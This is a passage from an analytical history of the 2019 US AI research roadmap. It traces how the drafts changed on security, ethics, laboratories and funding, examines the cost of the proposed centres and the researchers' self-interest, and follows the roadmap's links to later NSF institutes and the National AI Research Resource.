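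| Subject | January slides | March summary | May draft | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared data, software and computing | Open national AI platform | Open AI platforms and facilities | Open AI platforms and resources | Same as May |
| Long-running research challenges | None | Included | Included | Included |
| Research centres | Larger, longer grants, but no centres | National centres, no size given | Staff and budget in the body only | Staff in the summary, budget in the body |
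| Laboratories | None | National AI Laboratories | Mission-Driven AI Laboratories | Same as May |
| Existing grant programmes | None | None | Protect and expand | Protect and expand |
| Education and workforce | Broader AI education | Three items | Five items | Seven items in the summary, eight in the body |
| Ethics and policy | One of four main recommendations | A clause about courses | A section in the body, a clause in the summary | A section and its own entry in the summary |
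| Future of work | A line under ethics and policy | Retraining only | A section in the body | A section and its own entry in the summary |

Comparing only the summaries overstates how much was new in August. The staff numbers for the research centres, for example, first appear in a summary in August, but were already in the body of the May draft and on the slides of 2 May.

### Security: a change with a recorded cause

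In January, Gil and colleagues listed six societal drivers. The sixth was "Transform Cyber Defense and Security", on the grounds that AI could make up for a small cyber defence workforce. The March summary had five: healthcare, science, education, business and social opportunity. Its text did not mention security, although its list of future uses still included "resilient cyber-physical systems".

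On 9 April the council discussed whether the roadmap should mention national security. Bradley, who had heard about the subject repeatedly in Washington, saw "good reasons to not completely skate around security", according to the Computing Community Consortium's minutes. Selman liked the idea of mentioning it. The next line of the minutes reads, "Yolanda wanted to push the academic roadmap and not include it." Gil was not on the call, so someone else, probably Selman, was reporting her view. Bradley asked whether anyone thought mentioning security was a bad idea, nobody replied, and Selman agreed to add it.

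In the May draft, Gil and Selman restored the sixth driver under a broader name, "Transform National Defense and Security". The decision in April is the best-documented cause of any change to the roadmap. It is less clear why the March list omitted security. Gil's preference would explain it, but she cannot have objected very strongly, since slides bearing her name listed cyber defence both in January and on 2 May. Another possible explanation is that the March list reused the five drivers from the early workshop plans. Nobody updated the final report's account of the workshops, which lists the same five.

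The section was narrower than its new name. Most of it was about phishing and stolen passwords, and its main example of a future system was an emergency centre that evacuates 10 million people before a hurricane. It did not discuss weapons, intelligence or military operations. The May version did warn that the United States had to win a "cyber arms race". By August, Gil and Selman had replaced that sentence with a bland one about the benefits of AI for cybersecurity and defence. They kept the heading and added national defence to the list of drivers in the summary. Security therefore affected the case made to Washington much more than the proposed research.

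### Ethics: changes that followed public comments

Ethics and policy made up one of the four main recommendations in January. By March, all that remained was a clause giving priority to courses in AI policy, law and safety engineering. The May draft had full sections on ethics and policy and on the future of work, but its summary barely reflected them. The separate August entries on these two subjects gave more prominence to material that was already in the May draft.

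The August text was more cautious than the May text. In May, Gil and Selman had proposed measuring how AI systems behave and using the results as "the basis for new laws" on responsibility and accountability. In August, they warned that "a single metric can easily miss concerns" and wanted measurements only to inform a wider legal and policy framework. They also called for research into settings where AI might do more harm than good, and dropped a sentence describing the spread of AI as a success story for the field.

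The plan for "AI-ready hospitals", where AI researchers could work with clinicians, collect data and test prototypes, changed in the same way. The May draft discussed privacy and limited researchers to working with patients who agreed to take part in a study. The August version kept those protections, but Gil and Selman also asked "could a patient opt out?" and what would happen if such a hospital were the only one in an urban neighbourhood or a rural area. They did not answer either question.

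Commenters had raised ethics, security and school education before these changes, so it is reasonable to credit them with some of the new text. The May draft already recommended teaching AI from an early age, and the August version added incentives for teachers to train and substantial ethics content at every level. But the comments are unpublished, so nobody can match a particular comment to a particular sentence. The new passage on metrics fits the interests of Karen Levy and Andrew Selbst, whom the final report thanked for the first time, but this only suggests that they influenced it.

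### Changes whose cause can only be inferred

One of the four obstacles in the March summary was that excitement about "data-rich machine learning" had drawn faculty, students and courses away from other areas of AI. Gil and Selman presented this as a threat to the whole research plan. The complaint does not appear in the summary or findings of the May and August versions. The only clue to why is an unattributed remark in the April minutes that the roadmap should mention machine learning and robotics more specifically. There was also a practical reason to drop it, since many of the roadmap's participants worked on machine learning and might not have liked seeing their success listed as an obstacle.

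The proposed laboratories changed more. In March they were called "National AI Laboratories" and defined as government organisations, and VentureBeat put "national labs" in its headline. By 2 May they had become "Mission-Driven AI Centers", and by 13 May "Mission-Driven AI Laboratories". They no longer had to be government organisations. Instead, people with strong AI credentials would run them, "to bring together the research community", as Gil and Selman put it in August. The existing laboratories that Gil and Selman offered as models receive federal money but have outside managers. The California Institute of Technology, for instance, runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. The sources give no reason for the change, which left room for universities to run the laboratories with government funding.

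The protection for existing grants first appears in the May draft, and is not in the March summary or the overview on the 2 May slides. In the draft, Gil and Selman wrote that the new initiatives "cannot come at the expense of existing programs". They also asked for more money for those programmes, since agencies were turning down competitive proposals for lack of funds. The most likely explanation is that researchers who relied on ordinary grants feared that large centres would absorb the budget. The addition is in tension with one of the report's own findings, because the protected programmes include short-term grants to small laboratories run by a single investigator, which the report found had limited what the field could achieve.

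The language about American leadership became milder in prominent places, though this seems to have been a change of wording more than of opinion. In May, the sixth finding began, "U.S. leadership in AI is at risk". The August version said that American investment would "catalyze major scientific, technological, societal, and economic progress". Gil and Selman also removed two sentences about world leadership from the summary, along with a boast that no other country had produced a comparable long-term research vision. But they still wrote that investment would let the country "take the forefront", and they added a phrase about preserving US leadership to the section on graduate courses.

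A smaller change, in how the project was described, bears on the roadmap's title. In March, Gil and Selman described the project as a study by "leading AI experts". The May version described it as a study based on workshops with "broad representation from the AI community", and the August version as a "community effort". The workshop participants were the same in all three versions. The August summary no longer included the claim of broad representation, possibly because a reader had questioned it.

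### What the final report recommended

The final report has six findings:

1. AI could bring large benefits to society and the economy.
2. Achieving them will take more ambitious research, with large teams and new kinds of organisation.
3. Universities and companies need each other, but companies hold most of the data, computing power and engineers.
4. Demand for AI experts far exceeds supply, and the field lacks diversity.
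5. The rapid spread of AI systems raises serious questions for society.
6. Large American investments would produce major progress.

The main recommendation was a national AI infrastructure with four parts. Open platforms would provide data, software, stores of knowledge and places to test systems. Series of research challenges would build on one another, with rules that the competitors themselves would update each year, as in the RoboCup robot football competitions. The other two parts were new institutions, and Gil and Selman gave sizes for both:

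| | National AI Research Center | Mission-Driven AI Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Long-term research on one broad theme | Research in a real setting, such as a hospital or school |
| Researchers | 100 faculty and 50 visiting fellows | 50 permanent researchers and 50 visitors |
| Engineers | 200 | 100 to 200 |
| Others | 500 students | 100 experts in the subject and support staff |
| Research funding | About $100 million a year | About $100 million a year, with a separate operating budget |
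| Duration | At least 10 years | "Several decades" in the body, "decade-long" in the summary |

A single centre would thus cost at least $1 billion. Gil and Selman did not say how many centres or laboratories the country needed, so the total cost can't be calculated. They also did not show how they arrived at $100 million. Divided among everyone listed, that is about $118,000 a year per person at a centre and $250,000 to $333,000 at a laboratory. Part of the difference is that students, who cost relatively little, would make up more than half of the people at a centre.

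The amount is reasonable for a national laboratory. The report put the yearly budgets of the institutions it used as models at more than $165 million for the National Center for Atmospheric Research, over $430 million for the SLAC accelerator laboratory and nearly $1.5 billion for the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. But the amount would have been a huge increase for AI research at universities. The existing AI centres the report described had between about 100 and 130 people each, counting visitors and students, while one of the new centres would have had 850.

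The other recommendations covered the existing grant programmes and the workforce, from school lessons to retraining for technical workers whose skills were no longer in demand.

### Were the researchers asking for money for themselves?

Most workshop participants worked at universities, and the report proposed that the government hire more university researchers, give them engineers and computers, and fund them for a decade or longer. It predicted that the centres would make academic careers "significantly more attractive". Researchers would also keep much of the control, including over the research challenges, where AI researchers "(rather than outsiders)" would define the problems.

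Some of the arguments for funding were weak. On their slides of 2 May, Gil and Selman compared AI with the Apollo programme, the Hubble telescope, the Human Genome Project and LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves. They described most of these projects as high-risk but investment in AI as "low-risk high-return". They offered no evidence for the low risk, and all four examples were successes. They left out the Superconducting Super Collider, which Congress cancelled in 1993 after spending about $2 billion. The final report makes a weaker claim, that AI is "ready for similar forward leaps", but it still compares AI only with successes. It also gives Apollo's cost in 2019 dollars ($144 billion) but the genome project's in 1991 dollars ($2.7 billion).

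Another edit suggests that someone noticed the problem of self-interest. In May, Gil and Selman argued that universities were the best home for "necessarily disinterested" work on AI and society. In August they dropped those two words and argued instead that universities and companies had different incentives. The new argument is easier to defend because universities have interests too.

The case for shared public resources doesn't depend on whether the researchers stood to gain from them. As Selman had told the council, outsiders could not build for themselves what the big companies kept private. According to the May draft, Google's knowledge graph held 1 billion entities and 70 billion statements about them. No university could match that. Public datasets had also proved useful before. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, helped produce the 2012 breakthrough in computer vision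 that made deep learning famous, and companies profited from it as much as anyone.

A sceptical official could have replied, partly on the report's own evidence, that industry would provide the tools without a large federal programme. Companies gave a good deal away, including Facebook's PyTorch, a widely used free program for building neural networks. But companies share what suits them, and they can stop. The May draft mentions a popular Google data repository that the company closed within months. Gil and Selman added in August that advertising and product recommendations drove most AI research in industry, leaving a lot of useful work undone.

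The argument about access therefore strongly supports open data and computing for people outside the big companies. It gives much less support to centres of 850 people at $100 million a year, and the researchers' own interest should make a reader most careful about that proposal.

### The release and the commission's copies

The CCC released the final report on 6 August 2019, and Wright set out all the findings and main recommendations in a blog post the next day. On 12 September, CRA offered summary slides and encouraged readers to use them "when sharing the community vision". The CCC and AAAI presented the roadmap at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Seattle in February 2020.

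Some officials had seen the proposals much earlier. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that Congress created in 2018, had copies of the January slides, the March summary and the 2 May slides. They became public in 2020, when the commission gave them to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, under the Freedom of Information Act. The May slides include a short, nine-page version that would have suited a briefing. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was both a commissioner and an adviser to the roadmap.

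The copies show that the commission had the material, but not who sent it, whether anyone presented it or what the commissioners thought of it. There is little reason to connect the copies with the security driver, because that driver was already on the January slides and the explanation for its return in the April minutes doesn't mention the commission.

### Later federal programmes

The White House updated its national plan for AI research on 21 June 2019, more than six weeks before the final roadmap. The Computing Community Consortium (CCC) reported that responses to a public request for information had informed the update, and that it had submitted one itself, which gave it a direct way to influence the plan, separate from the roadmap. In the final roadmap, Gil and Selman still cited the plan's 2016 edition and described the roadmap as consistent with it.

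The roadmap also used ideas from the government. A 2018 workshop report, published by the federal programme that coordinates computing research, had already discussed the open knowledge network, Selman's favourite proposal. Gil and Selman drew on that report when they listed the features the network should have.

The closest match to the roadmap's research centres is the NSF's National AI Research Institutes. The NSF invited proposals in October 2019, two months after the final report, and announced the first seven institutes in August 2020. Like the proposed centres, they bring several universities together around a theme and train students. They are far smaller, however, with about $20 million each over five years. That is $4 million a year, one twenty-fifth of what Gil and Selman had wanted. By 2025 there were more than 25 institutes, whereas the roadmap had proposed a few very large centres.

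The roadmap could have influenced this programme. The NSF had asked for it, and an NSF official had probably commented on the draft by April. But an agency needs months to prepare a call for proposals, and the NSF may have planned the institutes while the roadmap was still in draft. The similar dates and designs are much weaker evidence of influence than exists for the Robotics Roadmap, which the head of the NSF's computing directorate publicly named as the basis of a new programme.

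The National AI Research Resource has more in common with the open platforms. It is meant to give researchers access to computing power, data and AI models they could not otherwise afford. Congress ordered a plan for it in a law that took effect in January 2021, and in 2023 a federal task force put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. The NSF and its partners began a pilot in January 2024, and in 2025 the agency sought an organisation to run a permanent version.

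The roadmap also has personal links to the national resource. Fei-Fei Li, who had chaired the San Francisco workshop, sat on the task force, and the security commission had recommended a pilot in 2020. But Li and her Stanford colleague John Etchemendy also campaigned for a national research cloud that year, so the idea had other supporters. The emphasis also differed. The national resource centres on computing power, whereas Gil and Selman cut "cloud-scale computing services" from their summary between May and August and gave the knowledge network its own section.
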